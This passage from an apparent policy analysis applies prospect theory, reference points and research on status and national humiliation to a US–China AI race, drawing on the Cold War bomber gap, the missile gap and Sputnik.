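The obvious reference point is the present position. McDermott uses it as the default in her case studies, and Levy agrees that people usually measure from it when the situation is stable. A race in AI is not stable, so it is unclear what "the present position" means. It could be this month's gap, the gap when the president took office, or the widest gap anyone remembers. *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents* (2021) describes experiments by Schunk and Winter in which people saw options one at a time and had to decide when to stop. They behaved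 as if they compared each option with the best one so far. Epoch AI's figures put the American lead over China at between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. A president who measured from the widest gap would see the average as a loss, while one who measured from the narrowest would see it as a gain.

Leaders may also measure gains and losses from a future they want or expect. McDermott's example is a young professor with few publications. In her first years, her colleagues value her promise, so the short list is not a problem. As the tenure decision approaches, the same list becomes a disappointment. A government that has announced a date for leading the world in AI might also become disappointed with its position as that date approaches. Kahneman and Tversky, quoted by Berejikian and Zwald, thought that in many cases people measure from events "that are only imagined".

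Levy adds that social norms and comparison with others can shape where a state draws the line between gain and loss. It might therefore measure them from its rival's position, or from what it thinks it deserves. Taliaferro likewise describes officials who refuse to accept losses of relative power or prestige.

A theory would have to say which of these possibilities prevails. *Prospect Theory in International Relations* (Chung, 2014) reviews two attempts to improve on the list. Jonathan Mercer named five influences on the reference point: the status quo, aspiration, mental shortcuts, analogies and emotion. Butler built a mathematical model from the distribution of power, fairness, versions of the status quo and aspirations, but nobody had rigorously tested it when Chung wrote.

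The choice of reference point matters for peace as well as for prediction. Levy argues that loss aversion creates a bias towards the reference point, rather than towards the status quo as writers often say. This bias helps to preserve the status quo when leaders measure gains and losses from it, but pushes them to change things when they measure from somewhere else.

### Quick to accept gains, slow to accept losses

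People seem to get used to gains almost at once. Those who have just received an object typically ask about twice as much to part with it as others would pay to get it. After a series of losses, according to Levy, people tend to keep measuring from where they started and take risks to win everything back. McDermott also expects people to adjust slowly to losses and attributes this to loss aversion.

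There is less evidence that people adjust slowly to losses than that they adjust quickly to gains. Levy called the whole subject poorly understood and said the literature had few answers about how quickly different people adapt. But if governments do adjust more slowly to losses than to gains, the consequences are large.

Suppose the declining state's attack has a 40 percent chance of success. Its expected result is then −60, the same as the certain decline, so a government that went by expected value would be indifferent between the two whatever its reference point. The table applies the 1992 values for curvature, loss aversion and probability weights to three reference points.

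| Leaders measure from | Decline counts as | Success counts as | Failure counts as | Value of declining | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old position | −60 | 0 | −100 | −82.6 | −67.1 |
| Halfway down | −30 | +30 | −70 | −44.9 | −41.6 |
| The new, lower position | 0 | +60 | −40 | 0 | −16.4 |

Leaders attack if they still measure gains and losses from their old position. Once they have fully accepted the lower one, they refuse, because the attack would risk something they now regard as theirs, and loss aversion now weighs against it. The highest chance of failure they will accept drops from 76 percent to 31 percent, although the attack itself has not changed.

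Leaders who have adjusted halfway to the decline still choose to attack, but by a narrow margin. On these figures, they hold back only once they have adjusted about 60 percent of the way. The danger would therefore be greatest soon after the leaders recognised the decline, and it would fade slowly. If the rival kept pulling further ahead, their adjustment might never catch up with their losses.

The same arithmetic applies to a state that is not declining. Suppose a government at 0 could try a risky crash programme that would take it to +60 if it worked and −40 if it failed. If the government measures outcomes from its present position, it is in the bottom row of the table and refuses. If it has come to regard +60 as its rightful place, staying at 0 feels like a loss of 60 and success would only bring it level, so it is in the top row and takes the gamble.

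### How two states can lose the same thing

When one state gains something at another's expense, the winner may soon regard it as its own while the loser still considers it theirs. Each then believes it is defending what it has. Jervis pointed out in 1992 that having two actors makes a reference point even harder to identify, and in this case it also makes a settlement harder to reach.

Suppose the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, moved 60 points of advantage from China to the United States. If Washington has adapted to the advantage and Beijing has not, Washington would see lifting the controls as a loss of 60, and Beijing sees keeping them as a loss of 60. A compromise halfway would leave each side feeling a loss of 30. Under the value function, that loss has a value of −44.9, more than half of the −82.6 for losing all 60, so the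 compromise would spare each side less than half of the pain. If Washington had not yet adapted, it would see the same compromise as a gain of 30.

Levy infers from this pattern that states should find it easier to cooperate in sharing gains than in sharing losses. A government should also find it easier to deter a rival from making new gains than from recovering something it has lost. A threat that would stop Beijing from seeking a new advantage might therefore fail to stop it from trying to regain access to chips.

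### Possible reference points for Washington and Beijing

| Leaders measure from | The position in December 2026 | How it would look to them |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| First place | Still holds it | No loss yet, but being overtaken would be one |
| The widest recent lead | The lead is well short of 14 months | A loss already |
| A lead that keeps growing | Several measures show it shrinking | A loss already |
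| **China** | | |
| Trailing by some months, as in recent years | Still trailing, by less on some measures | No loss, perhaps a gain |
| Parity | Slightly behind | A small loss |
| Leadership by 2030, a goal the government set in 2017 | Three to four years left | A loss if the goal begins to look out of reach |
| Free access to foreign chips | US controls, tightened again in November | A loss already |

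Evidence from American politics best supports first place as the reference point. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds a prevailing sentiment in both parties, and outside government, that the United States must not lose the AI race. If first place is the reference point, Washington is currently at it and sees losses ahead.

Beijing's reference point is harder to identify. At the UN Security Council, the Chinese ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of maliciously obstructing others' technological development. That complaint fits a sense of entitlement to technology better than a claim to first place. Rendall and colleagues saw no clear public sign that China is racing for superintelligence. If it is not yet racing, its leaders may not see second place as a loss. If they adopted the goal of winning, they would start to see the same gap between the two countries' models as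 a loss.

The reference point also affects whether reassurance can work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make preventive war less likely by showing that it would not use powerful AI to trample other countries. The paper suggests that greater confidence in US restraint might be enough to keep rivals from going to war. This is plausible if Beijing measures losses from its present security, because a credible promise would remove most of the loss it fears. If Beijing instead measures from parity or from its own planned leadership, it would still be losing, however well the United States behaved.

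### The charge of circularity

With so many possible reference points, an analyst can fit prospect theory to almost any decision. If China launched a reckless crash programme, the analyst could say that it measured its position from parity, and if it did nothing, that it had grown used to trailing. Levy illustrates the problem with Saddam Hussein's refusal to leave Kuwait after invading it in 1990, which is consistent with two reference points. Saddam may have come to see Kuwait as his, so that withdrawal felt like a loss. Or he may still have measured from his position before the invasion, found that position intolerable and judged the risk of fighting the United States acceptable.

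Statements about loss may not settle the question either. A minister who already favours an attack may describe it as preventing a loss in order to win over colleagues. Levy warns that in such cases the preference produces the frame, and Jervis notes that a third factor could produce both.

McDermott infers how a leader saw the situation from speeches, archives, opinion polls, memoirs and the historical analogies the leader used, rather than from the decision itself. She trusts a memoir most where it makes its author look bad. She judges how risky an option was separately, by the spread between its best and worst results. By that measure, the declining state's attack, which could end at 0 or −100, is riskier than accepting −60, whatever the leaders feel and however the attack turns out. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon similarly treat psychological biases as hypotheses to test against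 what decision-makers believed, wanted or feared at the time.

Identifying how a leader framed a decision is easiest when the records are open and the decision is long past. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that policy deliberations in Beijing are opaque, so scholars must infer intentions from public messages and successive changes to rules. Predicting a frame is harder still. McDermott reports that psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tried it experimentally and had little success, beyond finding that people do not readily adapt to losses. She thinks that knowing a particular leader's history and goals might improve predictions.

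Another way to avoid circularity is to fix a rule for identifying losses and then apply it to many cases. In *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve*, Berejikian and Early studied 100 disputes that the United States had started under Section 301, a law that allows it to retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. They found American officials more resolute when trying to avoid a loss than when seeking something new. This is good evidence that loss affects a government's persistence, but weaker evidence about risk, since a trade dispute seldom threatens either side with ruin.

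Chung tested a fixed rule on 78 cases of interstate conflict, measuring a state's loss by its status deficit in the previous year, the gap between its rank in material power and its diplomatic standing. Chung predicted that states with a growing sense of loss would take more risks and so lose more of the wars they started, but found no significant effect. This is weak evidence about whether a sense of loss leads states to fight, because a state can take a great risk and win, and a sample of wars leaves out states that were content and stayed at peace.

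### Expectations as the reference point

Economists have tried to remove the analyst's freedom to choose the reference point by making it part of the model. In 2006 Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people measure gains and losses against what they expect to happen. *Optimistic versus Pessimistic* (2013) explains that these expectations must be rational, meaning that a person who expects to choose an option must prefer it when the time comes. Kőszegi and Rabin call this a personal equilibrium.

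In a simplified version, suppose the declining state's attack now has an even chance of success, which makes its expected result −50, slightly better than the certain −60. Leaders care about the result itself and about how it compares with what they expected, counting gains at face value and losses at 2.25 times face value. If they expected a gamble, they compare the result with each of the gamble's possible outcomes.

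| What the leaders expected | Accepting decline | Attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep the old position | −195 | −162.5 | Attack |
| To decline | −60 | −65 | Accept decline |
| To attack | −107.5 | −81.3 | Attack |

This state cannot rationally expect to keep its old position, because neither attacking nor letting the rival pull ahead guarantees it. Leaders surprised by the rival's breakthrough might still expect to keep it, and those who did would attack. Leaders who had long expected to fall behind would let it happen, even though attacking has the better expected result. By this reasoning, a government that learned early and gradually that it was losing its lead would be less dangerous than one that found out suddenly.

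The other two rows are both personal equilibria, in which leaders do what they expect to do, whether that is accepting decline or attacking. Kőszegi and Rabin add that people choose the consistent plan that leaves them best off, which here means accepting decline, at −60 compared with −81.3 for attacking. A government that has spent years preparing and publicly threatening a strike may be unable to choose its expectations this way. Similarly, *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) reports an experiment in which the status quo could turn people's caution into a taste for risk.

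The answer also depends on how people form expectations. *Do Losses Matter?* (2023) cites work by Hack and von Bieberstein, who suggest that people expect the average of the possible outcomes rather than any one of them. Leaders who expected to attack would then measure gains and losses from −50. Attacking would score −81.3 and accepting decline −82.5, nearly a tie.

Even so, analysts have a better chance of observing expectations than feelings of entitlement, because governments write down many of their expectations. For example, an intelligence agency may estimate that a rival will overtake the country within two years, before anyone decides how to respond. If the leaders believed the estimate, an analyst could use it to identify their reference point without knowing what they chose.

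## Loss of status and national humiliation

An intelligence agency that expects a rival to overtake its country is forecasting a fall in rank, which can happen without the country becoming poorer or less safe. If Chinese AI models overtook American ones tomorrow, American companies would still have every model they have today, but the United States would fall from first to second.

In political science, status means a state's standing in the eyes of other states. Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) treats it as rank within a group of states that see one another as competitors. Barry O'Neill, reviewing the book in Levy, Barnhart and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (2019), objects that rank leaves out the size of the gaps between states. If only rank counts, the United States loses no status when its AI lead shrinks from 14 months to one, and the whole loss comes when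 the last month disappears. If the gaps count too, it loses a little status with each month of lead lost, and its leaders have longer to get used to the decline.

A state has a status deficit when it ranks lower than it thinks it deserves, so it can feel a loss without ever having held the higher rank.

Joslyn Barnhart, whose book *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) is the subject of Rathbun, Larson and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIII-48* (2022), defines humiliation as the emotional response to a fall in status that people think they did not deserve. Unlike people who feel shame, humiliated people blame somebody else, and they also doubt their own power. By this definition, leaders who thought a rival had won the AI race fairly would not feel humiliated. They would be more likely to feel humiliated if they believed the rival had copied their models or cut off their supply of chips, and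 each side already has a grievance of this kind.

Status can push the declining state towards an attack or away from one. Suppose the state loses 40 points of status if it is overtaken, on top of the earlier scores (−60 for decline, 0 for a successful attack and −100 for a failed one). After a failed attack it might lose the same 40, because it ends up second either way, or it might lose 80, because the world would see the failure. The table gives the highest chance of failure at which the government would attack.

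| How the government judges | No status at stake | Failure costs as much status as decline | Failure costs twice as much status |
|---|---|---|---|
| By expected value | 60% | 71% | 56% |
| With the 1992 curvature and weights | 76% | 87% | 71% |

When failure and decline cause the same loss of status, the limit rises by about 11 points in both rows. A leader who cares about status will therefore take more risks even if he decides strictly by expected value, so concern for status is not by itself evidence for prospect theory. But fear of a humiliating failure makes both governments more cautious than they would be if status did not matter.

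### Status deficits and the start of conflicts

Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, tested whether states with less status than they deserve start more conflicts. He estimated a state's status from the diplomats that other states sent it, giving more weight to ties with high-status states, and used its material power to estimate the status it deserved. States with larger deficits were more likely to start wars and militarised disputes, a category that includes threats and displays of force. Conflict also seemed to raise a state's status over the following five and ten years.

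Barnhart notes in her review of Renshon's book that starting a conflict raised a state's status almost as much as starting and winning one. She suggests that other states may learn more about the attacker's ambition, and its willingness to make sacrifices for it, than about its strength. Renshon likewise thinks that states fight for status because fighting raises it, whereas earlier scholars had attributed such wars to frustration.

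Renshon also found that dissatisfied states tended to pick opponents that were weaker than themselves but had higher status, as one would expect of states trying to impress others at low risk. But Robert Trager, another of the reviewers, wonders whether the definition of dissatisfaction produces this result. For a state that ranks third in power and tenth in status, most possible opponents are weaker and several have higher status, whatever its motives.

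The measure is also doubtful because governments have good reason to send diplomats to a state that has just started a war, if only to watch it. Marina Duque, whose book was the subject of BISA's *Author Meets Critics* (2026), a panel at a British international studies conference, argues that status comes from patterns of relations between states, not from attributes such as military or economic resources. If she is right, the gap between a state's power and its diplomatic standing does not show how much status the state has been denied. Overtaking the United States in AI might then bring China less status than its leaders expect.

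Chung did not find that such states lose more of their wars, which is compatible with Renshon's result if these states start more conflicts but choose them carefully.

### Experiments on threatened status

*Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (Renshon, 2015) tested whether a threat to status causes people to make worse decisions. The participants were 77 senior officials and military officers from a Harvard programme and 64 other adults from the Boston area. Some wrote about a time at work when they might lose status, while others wrote about gaining it or about an ordinary day.

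They then played a game about a war over an island. Each player started with half of the island and 100 soldiers worth ten cents each, and could stop at any time and keep the money that was left. Capturing the whole island would have won $200, but the game pushed players back every round and nobody won. The number of soldiers a player spent showed how far he or she had persisted in a losing war.

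People who had written about losing status felt lower in status and said they valued it more. On average they also spent more soldiers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect depended on power, which Renshon measured by how many people the players had managed and how powerful they felt. Writing about losing status led players with little power to spend more soldiers and those with a lot of power to spend fewer. Each of these groups was small, since 141 people were divided among three essays.

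Renshon warns that a leader with a great deal of power, such as a president, may think like someone with little power if he believes his state is in decline. The experiment also provides little evidence about gambling to recover a loss, because winning the island would not have restored the status the players had imagined losing at work.

Barnhart had Americans read short accounts of US military failures, or of other countries ignoring American rights, and compared them with people who read nothing. The readers were more supportive of aggressive policies, and anger explained more of the difference than humiliation or shame did. Masterson (2020), in *National Humiliation and International Conflict*, points out that the accounts also gave readers information about the world. Someone who reads about a military failure may want a tougher policy because the country now seems less safe.

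Masterson (2022), in *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences*, avoided this problem by having some people write an essay meant to make them feel humiliated, then asking all participants about an unrelated crisis in which the United States might use force. He told some that force would be very costly and others that it would not. Humiliated people supported force more, because learning of a high cost reduced their support less than it reduced other participants' support. In a laboratory game with cash at stake, humiliated people were also more likely to attack when attacking cost them money.

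Giving less attention to possible harm can change a government's decision even without the effects that prospect theory describes. In the declining state's original choice, failure is 40 points worse than decline. A government that decided by expected value but noticed only half of that difference would accept up to a 75 percent chance of failure, instead of 60 percent.

### Whom defeated states attack

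Barnhart also found that in the ten years after losing a war, a state was 42 percent more likely to start a conflict than states that had not lost, so a 10 percent chance would become about 14 percent. Most such conflicts stop well short of war. In a later study, Barnhart found that defeated states also started more disputes than states that had won or fought to a draw, which makes it less likely that defeated states are simply quarrelsome ones. But defeat can also change a country's government, economy and army in ways that make conflict more likely, whether or not anyone feels humiliated.

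Minor powers tended to target the state that had beaten them, while great powers more often targeted a third state, especially once 20 years had passed since the defeat. Barnhart's main example is France, which lost a war and the territory of Alsace-Lorraine to Germany in 1871. It annexed Tunis ten years later and then part of the Congo. She argues that colonies let France show it was still a great power with less risk than fighting Germany again. Joseph Parent, one of her reviewers, replies that other European empires were expanding in much the same way, although only France had lost that war.

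Barnhart expects humiliated states to wait until they have recovered and then choose fights they can win, since a second failure would be worse than the first. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) argues similarly that a severe defeat reduces a state's later conflicts and redirects those that remain.

### Anger, standing and the recovery of a loss

These studies describe three reasons a state might use force after losing status. Its leaders may be angry, they may want to restore its standing before an audience, or they may be gambling to recover what it lost. Prospect theory describes only the last of these, and the three lead to different behaviour.

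| | Anger | Restoring standing | Gambling to recover a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely target | The state that leaders blame | Any state whose defeat would impress others | Whoever holds what the state lost |
| Likely timing | Soon, unless the state is too weak | When victory looks likely | Before leaders get used to the loss |
| Odds | Leaders pay little attention to them | Good | Worse than leaders would accept if secure |
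| Would a secret attack do? | Yes, if it hurts the enemy | No | Yes, if it works |

The behaviour of defeated great powers fits the second column best. They wait and attack weaker third parties, whereas a leader gambling to recover a loss would accept poor odds to regain what was lost. Minor powers that seek revenge look angrier. According to a review for ISSF, an international security forum, Barnhart sees both motives in the scramble for Africa, so a single case can combine them.

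Better evidence would come from records of the odds that advisers gave leaders before a decision. If humiliated leaders regularly attacked when told they would probably fail, that would be evidence against the desire to restore standing as their motive. Experimenters could also vary whether anyone else learns the result of a gamble and whether winning it restores what the player lost. A covert cyberattack on a rival's AI data centres would not raise a state's standing unless others found out, so a government that chose one would probably have another motive.

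### China's century of humiliation

The Chinese government teaches its citizens that foreign powers humiliated China for a century, from the start of the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949. In those years Britain took Hong Kong, Japan took Taiwan, and foreign armies occupied Beijing more than once.

Official Chinese accounts give technological backwardness as a main cause of the country's humiliation. Britain had steam-powered gunboats and China did not, and according to a familiar slogan, the backward get beaten. Chinese leaders have drawn on this lesson to justify investment in science, and now in AI. Historians also blame corruption, poor organisation and rebellion at home. China lost the war with Japan that began in 1894 even though its two German-built battleships were larger than any ship in the Japanese fleet.

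China's sense of humiliation has not followed directly from the events. In Rathbun and colleagues' collection, Masterson notes that the phrase "never forget national humiliation" became popular only in 1915, more than 70 years after the First Opium War. That year, Japan presented China with demands for territory and influence. Under Mao, official history emphasized the Communists' victory more than China's suffering. The humiliation narrative returned in the early 1990s, after the protests of 1989, when the government began a Patriotic Education Campaign in schools and the news media.

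Scholars disagree about the role of China's humiliation narrative. Zheng Wang and William Callahan argue that it makes China's disputes more likely to escalate. Masterson sees the timing of such stories as strategic, since groups spread them when they can blame the humiliation on their opponents and want support for costly policies. He adds that historians cannot easily tell whether leaders who talk of humiliation feel it or are justifying a conflict they already wanted.

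Leaders' private statements are better evidence than their speeches, but they still need careful reading. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin told a meeting of China's top leaders that he had been too angry to speak. His government protested and suspended talks with the United States, but did not use force. The word "humiliating" can also mislead. In a 1965 draft memo, the American defence official John McNaughton gave avoiding a humiliating defeat 70 percent of the weight among US aims in Vietnam. He explained that he meant the damage to America's reputation as a guarantor, which concerns allies' trust in its promises more than its rank.

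A narrative that leaders adopt for convenience may limit what they can do later. *Catching Fire*, an analysis of more than 1.6 billion Chinese social media posts, found that when people posted about national humiliation, their followers became more likely to do the same and to post about using military force. Leaders who encouraged such feelings could find a compromise over chips or Taiwan harder to defend at home. The posts do not show whether this pressure has ever changed a decision in Beijing, and censors influence what people can post.

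### States that seek status peacefully or accept decline

Barnhart describes several responses to humiliation besides force. A state can protest, withdraw for a time, or acquire symbols of high status such as aircraft carriers and space programmes. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into space, and days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. President Kennedy asked which space project would give dramatic results and was one the United States could win at, and he chose a Moon landing. This was a costly gamble to raise the country's standing, and it threatened nobody. A leading AI model could serve the same purpose, since public releases and benchmarks let other countries see who is ahead.

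Smaller states have fewer such options, but they can still defend their position. *Status preservation vis-à-vis hegemonic misrecognition* (Wu, 2026) describes how Canada and Denmark responded when their ally, the United States, failed to respect their sovereign status. They signalled their standing, appealed to international norms, built ties with other countries and made selective concessions.

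Great powers have also given up contests for status. Renshon argues that Germany provoked crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 to make Britain and France treat it as a world power. Levy replies that in 1911 and 1912 Germany abandoned its naval race with Britain, moved money back to its army and reached a temporary détente. He calls this a case of a great power unwilling to fight for status, although Germany went to war for other reasons two years later. In 1901 Britain accepted that the United States would build and control a canal across Central America, and with it American predominance in the region.

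A humiliated state may stay quiet only temporarily. Russia withdrew from European disputes after losing the Crimean War in 1856, and its foreign minister said it was "concentrating". In 1870, while France and Prussia were at war, Russia repudiated the peace treaty's limits on its Black Sea fleet.

*Political Polarization and Responses to Status Threats in Great Power Politics* (2026) argues that a declining great power can raise the resources to reassert its status if it is united, but that retaliation becomes its only feasible option if it is deeply divided. By this argument, a deeply divided United States would be more likely to retaliate against China for taking the lead in AI than to try to regain it. But private companies pay for most American AI development, so the country could keep building even if its politicians were deadlocked.

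## Believed technological inferiority: the bomber gap, the missile gap and Sputnik

Between 1955 and 1961, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, first in long-range bombers and then in intercontinental missiles. They were wrong both times. The US government has since declassified many of its estimates, so historians can compare what officials believed with what the Soviet Union actually had.

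A mistaken belief affects leaders' choices as much as a correct one until something exposes the mistake. With the 1992 values, the leaders of the declining state would attack even if they expected to fail about three times in four, because they thought a fall to −60 was certain. If no decline was in fact coming, doing nothing would have left the state at 0, while attacking would have left it at about −30 on average, because a failed attack would still have brought retaliation worth 40 points.

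### The bomber gap

In 1955, Soviet pilots flew the Bison, a new heavy jet bomber, past the reviewing stand at an air display. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same 10 aircraft seem to have flown past more than once in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. American analysts assumed that many others were under repair and concluded that the Soviet Union might have 40, though the 10 were probably all the Bisons in existence.

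In 1954, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956, they forecast 400 Bison jets and 300 Bear turboprops. Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 that served as tankers.

The 1956 estimate acknowledged that there was too little intelligence to forecast the size of the Soviet bomber force with confidence, so analysts based the forecast of 700 bombers on what they thought Soviet leaders would want. They reasoned that because long-range missiles were not ready, Moscow would have to rely on bombers to threaten the United States and would therefore build many. The estimate also warned that Soviet leaders might prefer to concentrate on missiles, which they did, but it gave no figures for that possibility.

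In July 1956, the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers, but the photographs showed none. Analysts then studied the aircraft factories, and by 1958 their forecasts were close to reality. By then Congress had given the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

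### The missile gap

Until early 1957, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have its first operational intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. These events made the analysts' forecasts less accurate. In December they moved the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and forecast up to 500 missiles by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union actually had four.

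The table compares later forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers analysts eventually established. The 1960 forecasts and the established numbers come from an essay by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The 1961 figures come from an intelligence estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

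| Date of forecast | Period covered | Intelligence agencies | Air Force | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| September 1961 | 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

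The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and may have been ahead from that year, and it was certainly ahead by 1961. Some of the fears were justified, however. The analysts also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe, and the new evidence in 1961 supported that figure.

### Why the estimates stayed too high

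American analysts had very little evidence about the Soviet missile programme. Western agencies had no well-placed agents in it for most of the 1950s, and the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The evidence they did have suggested a small programme. In August 1959, a panel of missile experts found that the Soviet Union had carried out 25 ICBM tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 the panel had expected. In 1960, another group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could not confirm any outside the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a large programme might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they had found no trace of them.

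The forecasters were right that a lack of evidence for deployment did not prove that no deployment had occurred, but it should still have lowered their estimates. If a large programme had a 50% chance of leaving visible traces, finding none should have halved the odds that it existed.

Garthoff also describes a habit of leaning towards the worst plausible case. Analysts thought an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money on extra insurance. That rule is sensible for deciding how many missiles to buy but dangerous for deciding whether to attack, because an overestimate could then start a needless war. A president who received a single figure could not easily tell how much caution had inflated it.

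Some analysts would have preferred to give no figures. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimates, wrote in a draft briefing note of February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was fragmentary, but the threat was so important that his staff felt they had no choice. The note is now part of CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). It seems that the greater the feared loss, the harder it was to say that nobody knew its size. A forecast of 140 to 200 launchers also made a gap look certain and left only its size in doubt. Because of the certainty effect, that could make leaders readier to gamble.

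The military services had money at stake in estimates of Soviet missile strength. In a 1960 estimate, the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, the Air Force expected about 200, and the CIA's figure fell in between. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force because it would operate most of the American weapons built in response. The Army and Navy competed with it for funds, which may have helped them come closest to the truth, though even their figure was more than ten times too high. Any self-interest may have been unconscious. The Air Force's intelligence chief argued that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, and anyone who believed that would expect a large force. His successors' forecasts remained well above everyone else's even after satellites had photographed most of the likely launch areas.

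In 1959, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, testified that there was no missile gap, because analysts were now estimating what Soviet leaders intended to build rather than what they could build. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the method to hide bad news, and they cross-examined the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, for an afternoon. John F. Kennedy, a senator who supported the Air Force's case, made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

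The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistaken American belief in a missile gap. He announced in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts were treating this as fact. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The bluff may have backfired, because it strengthened the case for the American missile programmes that left the Soviet Union further behind.

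### How satellites corrected the count

In August 1960, the first successful American spy satellite, part of the CORONA programme, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. By September 1961, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. Their evidence had changed much more than their forecasting method.

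The correction was a loss for Khrushchev. His claims of superiority collapsed during a crisis over Berlin, and some historians think this contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

American analysts failed for four years to count Soviet missiles accurately, and succeeded only when they could photograph the launch sites. AI is harder to count than missiles. Photographs of a data centre would reveal its size but not what the models inside it can do. Rival governments can test released models, so exaggerated claims about them should not last long, but claims about unreleased models are harder to check. American officials could overestimate a Chinese laboratory because of its announcements, while Chinese officials could overestimate American companies by assuming that their best models are still secret.

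### Sputnik and the closing window

Sputnik was a real achievement. The rocket that launched it was a version of the new Soviet ICBM, with about a million pounds of thrust and enough power to carry a heavy nuclear warhead to the United States. But the rocket made a poor weapon because it was bulky and needed an enormous amount of ground equipment. The Soviet Union deployed it at only four operational launchers before moving on to smaller missiles.

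Many Americans concluded from Sputnik that the Soviet Union had moved ahead in science and in military power generally. Eisenhower disagreed, remarking that the Soviets had merely put "one small ball in the air". His popularity fell sharply (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

Five weeks after the launch, the Security Resources Panel, a group of outside experts, gave Eisenhower a secret study of how to protect the country from nuclear attack. The panel's *Report to the President* (1957) is usually called the Gaither Report, after its first chairman. An appendix divides the future into four periods, assuming that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union changed its plans.

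| Period | What the panel expected |
|---|---|
| Late 1957 to 1959 or early 1960 | The United States could make a decisive nuclear attack, but a surprise attack could destroy its bombers on the ground |
| To 1961 or 1962 | Soviet ICBMs could make American bombers completely vulnerable, while the United States had no comparable missile force |
| To between 1970 and 1975 | Both countries would have many more missiles, and an attack by either could be decisive |
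| After that | Neither side could afford to lag, and a temporary technical advance could let one nearly annihilate the other |

The panel told Eisenhower that his country's position "might never be so strong again" and that "the next two years seem to us critical". A strong position today and a dangerous one tomorrow should tempt a declining state to gamble, yet the panel concluded that this was the best time to negotiate. It also presented the decline as avoidable if the government acted at once, which should have weakened the temptation.

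The panel used stronger language than its evidence supported. It conceded that the United States had too few solid facts about Soviet capabilities. Its production figures were also mixed. In 1956 the United States made twice as much steel as the Soviet Union and 58 times as many cars, but half as many machine tools. The panel gave most weight to Soviet spending on arms and heavy industry, which was growing quickly. When the second period began, the Soviet Union had four operational ICBM launchers.

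### What the fear produced

The panel proposed spending $19 billion over five years to strengthen American nuclear forces, at a time when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. It wanted the first American ICBM force to have 600 missiles instead of the planned 80. It proposed another $25 billion to protect civilians, mostly through air defences and fallout shelters.

Eisenhower rejected most of this. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), a congressional reprint of the study, records only a slight rise in defence spending at first. Kennedy later obtained more money for nuclear weapons but could not persuade Congress to pay for shelters on a large scale. According to Bird and Bird, Sputnik and the Soviet missile test led the US government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. In 1958 it founded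 NASA, the civilian space agency, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded research for the military. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

These measures look like the insurance that, according to prospect theory, people buy against unlikely disasters. But a government that judged the risks correctly might have taken many of them too, and some of the spending, such as the student loans, was useful whether or not there was a missile gap.

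The United States knew by late 1961 that it was ahead, but the arms build-up that the supposed missile gap had helped to justify continued, and the American force of Minuteman ICBMs grew to 1,000 by 1967. The Soviet Union then built up its own force, and by 1971 it had reached the 1,450 missiles that the Air Force had forecast for 1966. Garthoff argues that American analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and rarely considered that Moscow might be reacting to what Washington did. American fears of a missile gap may therefore have contributed to the later Soviet build-up, although Soviet leaders also had other reasons to want more missiles.

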